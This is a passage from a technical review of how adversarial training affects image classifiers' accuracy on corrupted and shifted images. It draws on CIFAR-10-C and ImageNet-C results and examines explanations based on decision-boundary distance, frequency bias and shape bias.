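|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 66.0% | 58.5% |
| 1/255 | 81.8% | not tested |
| 2/255 | 82.0% | 84.0% |
| 4/255 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| 6/255 | 77.8% | 79.7% |
| 8/255 | 75.5% | 76.7% |
| 10/255 | 72.6% | 73.5% |
| 12/255 | 69.4% | 68.5% |

The gain over ordinary training is probably exaggerated, because the ordinary networks were weak. Sridhar and colleagues trained them for 50 passes through the data, compared with 200 for the adversarial ones, and the ordinary ResNet-18 reached a clean accuracy of only 85.6%. The comparison between radii does not depend on the ordinary networks.

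However, the choice of baseline can affect whether adversarial training at 8/255 seems to help. The ResNet-18 trained at that radius scored 9.5 points above the weak ordinary network in this experiment, but 0.8 points below a much better one in Kireev and colleagues' experiment. Such differences between baselines could explain some of the early disagreement on CIFAR-10-C.

The one-step training by Kireev and colleagues reached about the same peak accuracy on corrupted images as multi-step PGD training, so the benefit also does not depend on an inner loop with many steps.

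The radius explains less of the disagreement about ImageNet. Kireev and colleagues reduced the computation needed for their search by using ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth ImageNet class at the usual image size. Corruption accuracy rose from 47.5% with ordinary training to 47.7% with the best ℓ∞ radius and 48.4% with the best ℓ2 radius. A small radius thus avoided the 10-point losses on ImageNet-C but did not bring gains like those on CIFAR-10-C. Larger gains on full ImageNet-C have come from methods that also train on clean images, such as AdvProp and pyramid adversarial training.

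Adversarial training helped most on severe corruptions. On CIFAR-10-C, the ℓ2-trained network gained 3.5 points at the lowest of the five severities and 13.9 at the highest. On ImageNet-100-C, it lost 0.8 points at the lowest severity and gained 2.5 at the highest.

These results could be slightly optimistic because Kireev and colleagues chose the radii on the same 15 corruptions used for the final test. They therefore repeated the selection on the benchmark's four extra corruptions and got the same radius in every case except ℓ∞ training on ImageNet-100, where the final accuracy did not change. They tuned only one number, which left little room to overfit. However, the extra corruptions come from the same four groups as the test corruptions, so the best radius could still differ for other kinds of corruption.

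### Which corruptions improve

The next table compares Kireev and colleagues' ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-C with Rusak and colleagues' ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. "AT" stands for adversarial training.

| Corruption | CIFAR-10-C, ordinary | CIFAR-10-C, AT at ℓ2 0.1 | CIFAR-10-C, AT at ℓ2 0.5 | ImageNet-C, ordinary | ImageNet-C, "free" AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 29.3% | 20.5% |
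| Shot noise | 60.1% | 86.4% | 85.1% | 27.0% | 19.1% |
| Impulse noise | 51.4% | 75.1% | 79.7% | 23.8% | 12.4% |
| Defocus blur | 83.8% | 87.1% | 83.7% | 38.7% | 21.4% |
| Glass blur | 56.6% | 77.2% | 81.5% | 26.8% | 30.8% |
| Motion blur | 79.1% | 82.3% | 80.0% | 38.7% | 30.4% |
| Zoom blur | 79.7% | 86.0% | 82.7% | 36.2% | 31.4% |
| Snow | 82.8% | 86.6% | 81.3% | 32.5% | 24.4% |
| Frost | 80.6% | 86.9% | 79.7% | 38.1% | 25.6% |
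| Fog | 88.5% | 77.5% | 61.5% | 45.8% | 5.8% |
| Brightness | 93.3% | 92.0% | 85.4% | 68.0% | 51.1% |
| Contrast | 76.4% | 63.5% | 50.5% | 39.1% | 7.8% |
| Elastic transformation | 84.4% | 86.9% | 82.4% | 45.2% | 45.4% |
| Pixelation | 76.7% | 89.9% | 86.5% | 44.8% | 53.4% |
| JPEG compression | 79.3% | 90.2% | 86.7% | 53.4% | 56.3% |
| Average | 74.6% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 39.2% | 29.1% |

On CIFAR-10-C, adversarial training improves accuracy most on images corrupted by noise. Training with an ℓ2 radius of 0.1 raised accuracy on the three noise corruptions by an average of 29 points, and these three account for about two-thirds of the overall improvement. Average accuracy on the other 12 corruptions rose from 80.1% to 83.8%.

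Kireev and colleagues state that ℓ2 training helped with every group of corruptions. Their figures for individual corruptions support this for noise, blur and digital damage, but average accuracy on the four weather corruptions fell slightly, from 86.3% to 85.8%. The gains on snow and frost did not quite make up for an 11-point loss on fog.

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on images corrupted by fog or contrast changes even at the smallest ℓ2 radius, 0.01, from 88.5% to 86.7% for fog and from 76.4% to 72.3% for contrast. The losses grew steadily with the radius. A classifier for a foggy environment might therefore do better with ordinary training, even though adversarial training raises average accuracy on corrupted images.

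The best radius also varied across the 15 corruptions. Accuracy peaked at a radius of about 0.05 on frost and at 0.5 on impulse noise, so 0.1 is a compromise that suits this particular test set.

Adversarial training improved accuracy on images with pixelation, JPEG compression and glass blur in both experiments, even though the networks, attacks and image sizes differed. Accuracy on noisy images rose greatly on CIFAR-10-C but fell for the ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. The adversarially trained ResNet-152 did about as well on Gaussian and shot noise as the normally trained one, so not all adversarially trained ImageNet networks lost accuracy on noise.

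### Comparison with noise and data augmentation

Adding Gaussian noise to training images is simpler than adversarial training and can work equally well, but its benefit depends on how many of the images are noisy. On CIFAR-10, Kireev and colleagues reached a corruption accuracy of 80.5% by adding noise to every image and 85.0% by adding it to half of them, using the best noise level in each case. When every image was noisy, the network adapted too closely to that one noise level.

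Noise training has an unfair advantage in this comparison because Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions. When the three noise corruptions are excluded, the network trained with noise on half of its images averages 83.9%, almost the same as the 83.8% from ℓ2 adversarial training, which adds no random noise to the training images.

Noise training has a clear lead on larger photographs. Adding noise to half of the training images raised accuracy on ImageNet-100-C from 47.5% to 55.2% but lowered clean accuracy by 2.8 points. Rusak and colleagues found a smaller drop in clean accuracy on full ImageNet when they fine-tuned an already trained ResNet-50 in the same way. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, corruption accuracy rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, while clean accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 points. On the corruptions other than noise, accuracy still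 rose from 42.3% to 47.1%.

They also tried adversarial noise training, in which a small generator network learns the distribution of random noise that most raises the classifier's loss at a fixed ℓ2 length, and the classifier learns to withstand it. Unlike PGD, the generator does not tailor a perturbation to each image. A version whose noise could be correlated between neighbouring pixels reached 50.4% on ImageNet-C. With the noise corruptions excluded, it scored 47.0%, no better than training with ordinary Gaussian noise.

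Noise training also gives some protection against attacks. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.001, about a quarter of a brightness level, the ResNet-50's adversarial accuracy was 18.1% with ordinary training and 28.1% with noise training. An adversarially trained network reached 58.5%.

On corruptions other than noise, AugMix, which blends an image with versions of itself altered by random chains of operations, did better than both adversarial training and training with noise. Its accuracy on full ImageNet-C was 48.3%, or 50.4% without the noise corruptions. On clean images, its accuracy was 77.5%, compared with 76.1% for ordinary training. However, Rusak and colleagues point out that one of its operations, which reduces the number of colour levels, looks much like JPEG compression.

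Adversarial training can further improve AugMix's accuracy on corrupted images. Kireev and colleagues raised AugMix's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 86.6% to 87.8% by adding ℓ∞ adversarial training and to 88.3% by adding ℓ2 adversarial training. The gain was smaller with a stronger version of AugMix, which includes a term that penalizes different outputs for different versions of the same image. That version reached 88.6% alone and 89.0% with either form of adversarial training.

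### Relaxed perceptual adversarial training

The ℓ2 norm is a poor measure of how different two images look. A small shift or rotation can change many pixel values without changing the apparent content. Kireev and colleagues therefore tried to limit the perturbation with a perceptual distance called LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which compares the features that a network computes from the two images:

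d(x, x′)² = Σ_l α_l ‖φ_l(x) − φ_l(x′)‖₂²

Here φ_l(x) is the list of features at layer l, and α_l is a weight fitted to people's judgements of which images look more alike.

An exact inner loop would have to project each perturbed image back to within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original. This projection has no simple formula because the distance depends on a neural network. An earlier method, Fast PAT, approximates the search with several steps, but training with it on CIFAR-10 took 9.4 hours.

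Relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT) perturbs the features directly. Suppose the distance uses only one layer, and write the classifier as h(φ(x)), where h is everything after that layer. An exact attack looks for an image x + δ whose features φ(x + δ) raise the loss and lie within ε of φ(x). RLAT instead solves

max L(h(φ(x) + δ̃), y) subject to ‖δ̃‖₂ ≤ ε

where δ̃ is a change to the features. The relaxation drops the requirement that some image actually produces the changed features, so the classifier also trains against combinations that no image could cause. In return, the projection only has to shorten δ̃ to length ε.

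The full method adds a perturbation at the input and at several later layers. It takes one step at each of them:

δ̃_l = ε_l × g_l / ‖g_l‖₂

where g_l is the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation at layer l. The limit ε_l is larger for layers with more features and smaller for deeper layers. The features come from the classifier in training rather than from a fixed network, so the original LPIPS weights no longer apply.

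RLAT took 1.8 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.3 hours for one-step adversarial training on pixels. The table gives its results on both datasets, with calibration error measured on the corrupted images.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C | Calibration error | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100-C | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% | 16.6% | 86.6% | 47.5% | 10.0% |
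| Noise on all images | 92.5% | 80.5% | 13.2% | 86.4% | 46.7% | 11.7% |
| Noise on half the images | 93.2% | 85.0% | 9.1% | 83.8% | 55.2% | 6.1% |
| ℓ∞ adversarial | 93.3% | 82.7% | 10.8% | 86.5% | 47.7% | 12.4% |
| ℓ2 adversarial | 93.6% | 83.4% | 10.5% | 86.3% | 48.4% | 9.4% |
| RLAT | 93.1% | 84.1% | 9.9% | 86.5% | 48.8% | 9.1% |
| AugMix with consistency term | 95.0% | 88.6% | 6.5% | 88.4% | 59.3% | 1.9% |
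| The same AugMix plus RLAT | 94.8% | 89.6% | 5.4% | 87.1% | 61.1% | 1.8% |

Replacing the ℓ2 distance with the perceptual distance improves accuracy less than moving from ordinary to adversarial training does. On CIFAR-10-C, RLAT was 0.7 points more accurate than ℓ2 training, and the standard deviation across three RLAT runs was 0.2 points. The gain comes mostly from noise and glass blur, while accuracy on fog and contrast fell slightly further. On ImageNet-100-C, RLAT was more accurate by 0.4 points.

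RLAT also improved every augmentation method that Kireev and colleagues combined it with. On ImageNet-100-C, the gain ranged from 0.6 points for adversarial noise training to 2.5 points for AugMix without its consistency term.

### Confidence on corrupted images

An ordinary classifier is usually overconfident on corrupted images because its accuracy falls faster than its confidence. Kireev and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced this problem on CIFAR-10-C. Calibration error fell from 16.6% to 10.8% with the best ℓ∞ radius and to 10.5% with the best ℓ2 radius.

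Part of that improvement could come from lower confidence on all images. To account for this, they applied temperature rescaling, which divides every logit by one constant before the softmax. They chose the constant that minimized the calibration error on clean images, without using the corrupted ones. The calibration error on CIFAR-10-C was then 11.3% with ordinary training, 5.8% with ℓ2 adversarial training and 5.1% with RLAT, so a better overall confidence level does not explain the whole gain.

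The results on ImageNet-100-C are weaker. ℓ∞ training raised the calibration error from 10.0% to 12.4%, while ℓ2 training lowered it to 9.4%. After rescaling, however, the error with ℓ2 training was 6.5%, about the same as the 6.4% with ordinary training. RLAT kept a small advantage, with an error of 5.4%.

Adversarial training with a small radius slightly increased calibration error on clean CIFAR-10 images, from 2.9% to between 3.7% and 4.0%. These networks remained overconfident, though less so than ordinary ones. The increase can be much greater at the larger radii used for defence. Croce and colleagues found that ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 networks had an average calibration error of 21% on clean images, compared with 4% for an ordinary network, and that most of the robust networks were underconfident.

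### Natural changes in the data

CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C contain synthetically corrupted images, so better scores on them may not carry over to changes that arise naturally. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori et al., 2020) studied many ImageNet models, including some adversarially trained ones. Kireev and colleagues summarize it as finding that improvements on synthetic shifts do not necessarily transfer to real ones.

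Adversarial training barely changed the accuracy of Kireev and colleagues' ImageNet-100 networks on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. ImageNet-A contains difficult natural photographs, such as ones with unusual backgrounds, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions. Ordinary training scored 5.9% on ImageNet-A, ℓ2 adversarial training 5.5% and RLAT 6.3%. On ImageNet-R, ordinary and ℓ2 adversarial training both scored 33.2%, and RLAT scored 33.1%. AugMix had improved accuracy on synthetic corruptions much more, but it scored only 5.5% on ImageNet-A and 31.5% on ImageNet-R. Adversarial training had improved these networks' accuracy on synthetic corruptions only slightly, so these results don't show whether a larger gain from adversarial training would transfer.

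On CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues found that networks with higher adversarial accuracy also tended to do better on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set, and CINIC-10, which takes images from another source. These networks' higher clean accuracy may again explain part of this.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, adjusted for clean accuracy in a benchmark of 706 robust models. They fitted a straight line that predicts a model's accuracy on changed images from its clean accuracy, and defined

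effective robustness = accuracy on changed images − accuracy predicted by the line.

For CIFAR-10, the accuracy on changed images gives equal weight to the 15 synthetic corruptions and to four natural shifts: CIFAR-10.1, the similar CIFAR-10.2, CINIC-10, and a set of renditions.

A ResNet-18 trained with PGD at the standard radius scored 83.4% on clean images and 64.6% on changed ones, which is 1.1 points below the prediction. A ResNet-18 trained with RLAT scored 94.7% and 80.3%, 4.0 points above the prediction. This advantage may not come from RLAT alone, because the network's clean accuracy is close to the 94.8% that Kireev and colleagues reported for RLAT with AugMix and higher than the 93.1% for RLAT by itself. The score on changed images also combines corruptions with natural shifts, so it is unclear how much of the advantage came from natural shifts. Under attack at the standard radius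 of 8/255, the RLAT network's accuracy was 0.1%, so training for corruptions gave no useful defence there.

Clean accuracy predicts corruption accuracy much better for adversarially trained networks than for ordinary ones. Under Gaussian and shot noise, a linear fit to clean accuracy explained almost none of the variation in corruption accuracy among ordinary networks, but about 80% among adversarially trained ones. Li and colleagues suggest that noise lowers the accuracy of ordinary networks by widely varying amounts, and that adversarial training reduces both the loss and its variation. Improving an adversarially trained network's clean accuracy should therefore usually improve its accuracy on noisy images too.

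Fog and contrast also weaken the defence against adversarial attacks. When Li and colleagues attacked images that were corrupted or otherwise changed, the adversarial accuracy of ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks fell by 18 percentage points on average, but by 30 on fog and 32 on contrast. On ImageNet, a network with 10 points more adversarial accuracy on ordinary images had only about one point more on foggy ones.

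## Why training on tiny worst-case perturbations affects much larger corruptions

Most corruptions change an image far more than the perturbations used in small-radius adversarial training do. Kireev and colleagues measured the ℓ2 distance between clean CIFAR-10 images and their corrupted copies. At the middle severity, the distance averaged 5.1 over the 15 corruptions, about 50 times their best training radius of 0.1. Resistance to attacks barely extends beyond the training radius, yet training at this radius raised accuracy on corrupted images by almost 9 points.

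The size of a corruption also poorly predicts its effect. Brightness changes and fog move images by similar distances, but adversarial training at radius 0.1 lowered accuracy by about 1 point on brightness and 11 points on fog. For elastic transformation, the distance even falls from 7.4 to 4.8 as the severity rises.

Researchers have tried to explain these effects by the distance from images to the classifier's decision boundary, the spatial frequencies a network relies on, and a shift from relying on texture to relying on shape.

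### Random noise and the distance to the boundary

Ford and colleagues begin with a classifier whose decision boundary is flat. Suppose the boundary lies at an ℓ2 distance d from a clean image, and every pixel value receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across it. That part is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The classifier makes an error when this variable exceeds d, so its error rate in noise is

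μ = Φ(−d/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Solving for the distance gives

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the boundary is at distance 0.23. The noise is much longer. Its typical length is σ√n, where n is the number of pixel values, which gives 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values. Nearly all of that length runs parallel to the boundary and does not cause errors. With only three pixel values, the typical length would be 0.17, which is less than the distance to the boundary.

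An attack, by contrast, can move the image straight towards the boundary. Such an attack of length 0.1 moves the image as far in that direction as one standard deviation of the noise, whose total length is 5.54. A small increase in the distance to the boundary can therefore remove many of the errors caused by noise. Doubling the distance from 0.23 to 0.47 cuts the error rate from 1% to about two in a million. Adding just 0.1 to the original 0.23, the training radius that worked best on CIFAR-10-C, would cut it to about 0.04%.

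The effect is much weaker in the other direction. Cutting the error rate on noisy inputs from 1% to 0.1% increases the distance to the decision boundary only from 0.23 to 0.31. This helps explain why training with random noise gives some protection against attacks, but much less than adversarial training does.

Neural networks have curved boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula fits them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies and used PGD to search for the nearest error. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most images lay close to the line the formula predicts. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated the most. Its nearest errors were further away than the formula predicted from its performance in noise.

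Errors can lie much closer to a particular image than the formula predicts. An ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". If the boundary were flat, the nearest "miniature poodle" error would be at distance 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. But an attack that allowed any wrong class found an error at 0.024, which the network labelled "indri", a kind of lemur.

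Failed defences provide further evidence of a link between robustness to noise and robustness to attacks. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that had seemed to resist attacks only because they gave the attacker useless gradients. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise.

### Curved boundaries and the isoperimetric bound

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality extends part of this argument to boundaries of any shape. Let μ be the share of noisy copies of an image that a classifier gets wrong, and suppose it is below one half. The inequality then implies that

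median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

The two sides are equal when the boundary is flat. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, wherever the errors are. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) had explored a similar idea on a simple artificial dataset in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. Ford and colleagues' version applies to noisy copies of real images, and the networks they measured came close to the bound.

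The inequality also implies that if at least half of the noisy copies are 0.47 or more from any error, the error rate in noise is at most about two in a million. But adversarial training moves errors away from clean images, while the inequality concerns distances from noisy ones. Consider a classifier that is right everywhere within distance 1 of a clean image and wrong everywhere else. It resists every attack on that image up to length 1, but at σ = 0.1 it misclassifies almost every noisy copy, because the noise has a length of about 5.5. The inequality therefore does not prove that adversarial training helps with noise. Whether it helps depends on whether networks have fairly flat boundaries, which is an empirical question.

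Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network is an exception. In Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, it scored 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a strongly non-linear solution, in which the network seems to round each pixel to black or white. Rounding cancels any change too small to cross the threshold, but a slightly larger change flips the pixel completely.

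The distance argument also applies only to noise with no preferred direction. It doesn't explain why fog and contrast become harder even at the smallest training radii.

### Averaging over a sphere and searching a ball

If robustness to noise is the goal, training on noise seems the more direct method. Yet adding Gaussian noise to every training image did less for corruption accuracy on CIFAR-10 than adversarial training did. Kireev and colleagues explain this by comparing what the two methods minimize. Gaussian noise in many dimensions has a nearly constant length, so noise training approximately minimizes an average over a sphere,

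E_{‖ρ‖₂ = σ√n} [ L(θ, x + ρ, y) ],

whereas adversarial training minimizes the highest loss within a ball of radius ε.

A low maximum loss over the ball guarantees a low loss everywhere inside it, including at the clean image, although the ball is tiny. Training for a low average loss on the sphere doesn't guarantee this for points inside the sphere.

To see whether this matters in practice, they added noise of different strengths to 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and measured the average loss. A network trained with noise of σ = 0.05 on every image had its lowest loss just below that level and higher loss with either more or less noise, which they call "σ-overfitting". A network adversarially trained at radius 0.1 did not show this pattern.

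Leaving half of each training batch clean largely fixed the problem on CIFAR-10, because the network then also had to do well without noise. Accuracy also improved on corruptions that add no noise. On motion blur, it was 79.1% with ordinary training, 72.0% with noise on every image, and 82.2% with noise on half of them. On zoom blur, it rose from 76.0% with noise on every image to 85.2% with noise on half. The network trained on half-clean batches was also trained with stronger noise (σ = 0.1 instead of 0.05), since each scheme had its own best level, so the clean images may not account for the whole difference.

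The fix only partly worked on ImageNet-100. When half the images were clean, the loss still peaked around σ = 0.2, where it was about 1.6 times its value at σ = 0.45. When every image was noisy, the best noise level was the smallest one tried, 0.001, and even that slightly lowered accuracy on corrupted images.

On ImageNet, Rusak and colleagues found that training on a single noise level gave higher accuracy on corruptions other than noise than training on a range of levels did. They kept half of each batch clean and compared a single level of 0.5, which gave 47.1% accuracy, with five levels between 0.08 and 0.38, which gave 45.2%. All five levels were weaker than 0.5, however, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of strength.

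Kireev and colleagues suggest that adversarial training avoids σ-overfitting because its perturbations are very short. On CIFAR-10, the best radius was 0.1, while the noise vectors in the two schemes had lengths of about 2.8 and 5.5. For small enough perturbations, both kinds of training are equivalent to penalizing the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Applying this penalty directly raised corruption accuracy by only 3.7 points, so smaller gradients explain less than half of the gain from adversarial training.

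### Low and high frequencies

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation for both the gains and the losses. A Fourier transform represents each colour channel of an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the image, like the shading of a sky, and high-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next, like fine texture.

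Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies. Gaussian noise has equal energy at all frequencies, so a larger share of its energy is at high frequencies. Blur mostly alters high frequencies, while fog and contrast changes mainly alter low ones. Yin and colleagues propose that adversarial training and noise training both teach a network to ignore high frequencies and rely more on low ones. If so, accuracy should rise on images with noise or blur and fall on images with fog or contrast changes.

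The losses follow this pattern and grow with severity. In Ford and colleagues' measurements, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored about 87% on the mildest fog and contrast changes, compared with 95% for an ordinary network, which is about the same gap as on clean images. At the highest severity, the adversarially trained network scored 44% on fog and 55% on contrast, while the ordinary network scored 77% and 86%.

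Networks can use high-frequency detail that people can hardly see. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet classifiers on heavily filtered photographs. Accuracy exceeded 50% when the images kept only nearly invisible high-frequency detail, and 30% when they kept only blobs of colour. A network that learns to ignore fine detail therefore loses information that helps it classify clean images.

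To measure sensitivity to each frequency, they added a single wave to an image:

x′ = x + r v U_ij

Here U_ij is a wave of ℓ2 length 1 with frequency (i, j), v is the size of the change, and r is randomly +1 or −1. With v = 4 on CIFAR-10, the ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and noise training greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies but slightly increased them at the lowest.

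A second test used filtered Gaussian noise, rescaled to length 8. The ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the other two networks when only the lowest frequencies remained, but the other two did much better when the noise contained high frequencies.

Yin and colleagues then built the proposed bias into a network by putting a fixed filter in front of it. A low-pass filter removes high frequencies from every image, and a high-pass filter removes low ones. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 and selected corruptions. The average covers 15 corruptions, with speckle noise and Gaussian blur replacing the usual Gaussian noise and frost.

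| Test images | Ordinary | Adversarial | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 87.3% | 92.4% | 93.8% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% | 74.5% | 53.7% |
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 68.8% | 60.0% | 36.2% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | 87.7% | 47.4% |
| Defocus blur | 84.6% | 83.6% | 90.6% | 74.9% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 81.9% | 88.1% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
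| Average of 15 | 77.3% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 67.5% |

The low-pass filter reproduced the pattern of gains and losses without adversarial training, and its average was 2 points higher. It helped more with blur but less with noise, perhaps because the low-frequency part of the noise passes through the filter. A preference for low frequencies could explain most of the benefit on blur, but the benefit on noise seems to need an additional explanation, such as a more distant decision boundary.

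Filters had similar effects on ImageNet. A low-pass filter lowered accuracy on fog from 57.2% to 40.3%, while a high-pass filter raised it to 64.6%. The low-pass filter also lowered accuracy on contrast changes, and the high-pass filter raised it.

Later work with other training methods also fits the account. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) describes a regularizer that makes networks rely more on low frequencies. It helped most with high-frequency corruptions on greyscale CIFAR-10-C images. *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias* (2024) treats the bias toward low frequencies as a side effect of adversarial training and tries to correct it.

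Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, found a possible mechanism in the network's weights. The first-layer filters of an adversarially trained AlexNet were visibly smoother than those of an ordinary one. When Chen and colleagues added mild Gaussian noise to the images, the adversarially trained network's first-layer output stayed about as smooth as before, while the ordinary network's first layer let the noise through. Adversarial training reduced the average roughness of filters across all layers by about 40% in AlexNet and GoogLeNet but increased it slightly in ResNet-50, so smoother filters may not be the full explanation.

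### Results that the frequency account does not predict

Training with low-frequency noise can make a network less accurate on fog, even though fog mainly alters low frequencies. Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with noise that had the same average strength as fog at every frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on fog fell at every severity, from 96.1% to 90.9% on the mildest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% on the most severe. They suggest that low frequencies are harder to ignore because they carry most of the content of a photograph.

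Contrast changes differ from added noise in another way. Reducing the contrast of an image by a factor c changes it by

C(x) − x = −(1 − c)(x − m),

where m is the image's mean brightness. The change is a scaled copy of the image itself, so it looks low-frequency only because photographs are. In fact it shrinks every difference in the picture by the same factor. A network that has learned to ignore small differences may then miss the ones that identify the object. This would explain why contrast becomes harder even at tiny training radii, but neither Yin and colleagues nor Kireev and colleagues tested it.

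Frost is a clearer counterexample. *FastDINOv2* (2025), a paper on faster training of a self-supervised image network, follows the Fourier approach and classes frost as a low-frequency corruption, along with fog, contrast and brightness. Yet small-radius adversarial training raised accuracy on frost by up to 7 points in Kireev and colleagues' experiments. *FastDINOv2* also reports that its training method improves robustness to low-frequency corruptions and infers from this that the network relies more on high frequencies. This inference is weak support for the account because it assumes the account is true.

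The drop in fog accuracy also depends on how training uses adversarial images. In Kireev and colleagues' comparison, AdvProp, which uses separate batch statistics for clean images, scored 88.2% on fog, almost the same as with ordinary training. Its average over all corruptions, 82.9%, was close to that of ordinary adversarial training. AutoAugment avoided the trade-off more completely. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, it raised accuracy to 95% on both fog and contrast and to 86% on average, even without its brightness and contrast operations. Networks can therefore improve on noise and blur without losing accuracy on fog.

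Adversarial perturbations can also be low-frequency. Yin and colleagues ran PGD on an ordinary network and found perturbations spread evenly over all frequencies. Against an adversarially trained network, the perturbations were concentrated at low frequencies, much like natural images. The inner loop evidently perturbs whatever the current network is still sensitive to. Removing high frequencies, for example with JPEG compression, is therefore not a reliable defence.

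ImageNet results are the hardest to reconcile with the distance and frequency accounts, which both predict gains on noise. Rusak and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50 lost accuracy on all three kinds of noise and on most kinds of blur. Lower clean accuracy could explain part of this loss, but Chen and colleagues controlled for it by using only photographs that both the standard and adversarially trained networks classified correctly before corruption. Adversarial training at ℓ2 radius 3 still lowered accuracy on the corrupted copies from 56.9% to 48.8% for ResNet-50 and from 58.3% to 38.8% for GoogLeNet. It raised accuracy only for AlexNet, from 35.1% to 44.9%. A radius of 3 is 15 times the largest that Kireev and colleagues tried on ImageNet-100, so these losses are weak evidence about small radii.

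Results on the public ImageNet-C images may understate some gains because the images are JPEGs. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network with Gaussian noise and tested it on Gaussian noise with and without compression. Without compression, it scored 67.5%, compared with 40.3% for ordinary training. On the compressed public images, the scores were 40.3% and 36.6%. Compression removed most of the benefit even though it changes the noise only subtly.

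The frequencies a network is most sensitive to depend on the dataset and architecture as well as the training method. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) found this by taking the Fourier transform of the gradient with respect to the image. A pattern found on CIFAR-10 therefore may not hold for larger photographs.

### Shape and texture

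Another explanation concerns the features networks use to recognize objects. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) argued that ordinary networks depend too much on texture, and that relying on shape makes them more robust. Noise and weather can easily obscure the texture of an animal's fur while leaving the animal's outline visible.

Adversarial training shifts networks from texture towards shape. Chen and colleagues showed networks images with conflicting cues, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, ordinary networks chose the shape about 25% of the time, compared with 67% for adversarially trained ones.

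They also removed shape and texture separately, again using photographs that both networks had classified correctly. Shuffling patches of a photograph destroys the overall shape but keeps much of the texture. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored 58.0% on these shuffled images, and the adversarially trained one scored 34.5%. On silhouettes, which have no texture, the ordinary network scored 4.0% and the adversarially trained one 22.3%. The pattern was less consistent on images with randomly changed textures, where the adversarially trained GoogLeNet did slightly worse than the ordinary one.

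Lower clean accuracy doesn't explain the shift. In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Zhu (2019) included an ordinary network that they deliberately undertrained. They used style transfer to change the textures of Caltech-256 photographs, then measured each network's accuracy on the photographs it had classified correctly before the change.

| Training | Original photographs | Photographs with changed textures |
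|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.3% | 16.8% |
| Ordinary, undertrained | 69.0% | 9.8% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ radius 1/255 | 79.1% | 22.1% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | 66.4% | 19.8% |

The adversarially trained networks did better than the ordinary one on changed textures, and the undertrained network did worse. The smaller radius also gave the better result, much as it does on CIFAR-10-C. On Tiny ImageNet, PGD training raised accuracy on changed textures from 7.3% to between 18% and 21%, depending on the radius. *Exploring Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) reached a similar conclusion by measuring how much information about the image and its label each layer retains.

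However, relying more on shape does not by itself make a network robust to corruptions. Chen and colleagues' ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet came to rely more on shape but lost accuracy on ImageNet-C. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) tested the link without adversarial training. Pretraining on edge maps, which show little but outlines, made networks rely more on shape but did not consistently improve their accuracy on corrupted images. Pretraining on stylized images increased both, but the paper suggests that the varied styles may improve accuracy by acting as data augmentation, and that the greater reliance on shape may be a by-product.

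Results from Kireev and colleagues' ImageNet-100 networks are consistent with this. Small-radius ℓ2 adversarial training raised accuracy on stylized images only from 16.6% to 17.7%, and accuracy on corrupted images by about one point. Adding noise to half of the training images raised accuracy on stylized images only slightly more, to 18.9%, but raised accuracy on corrupted images by almost 8 points.

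## How well ordinary adversarially trained classifiers detect out-of-distribution inputs

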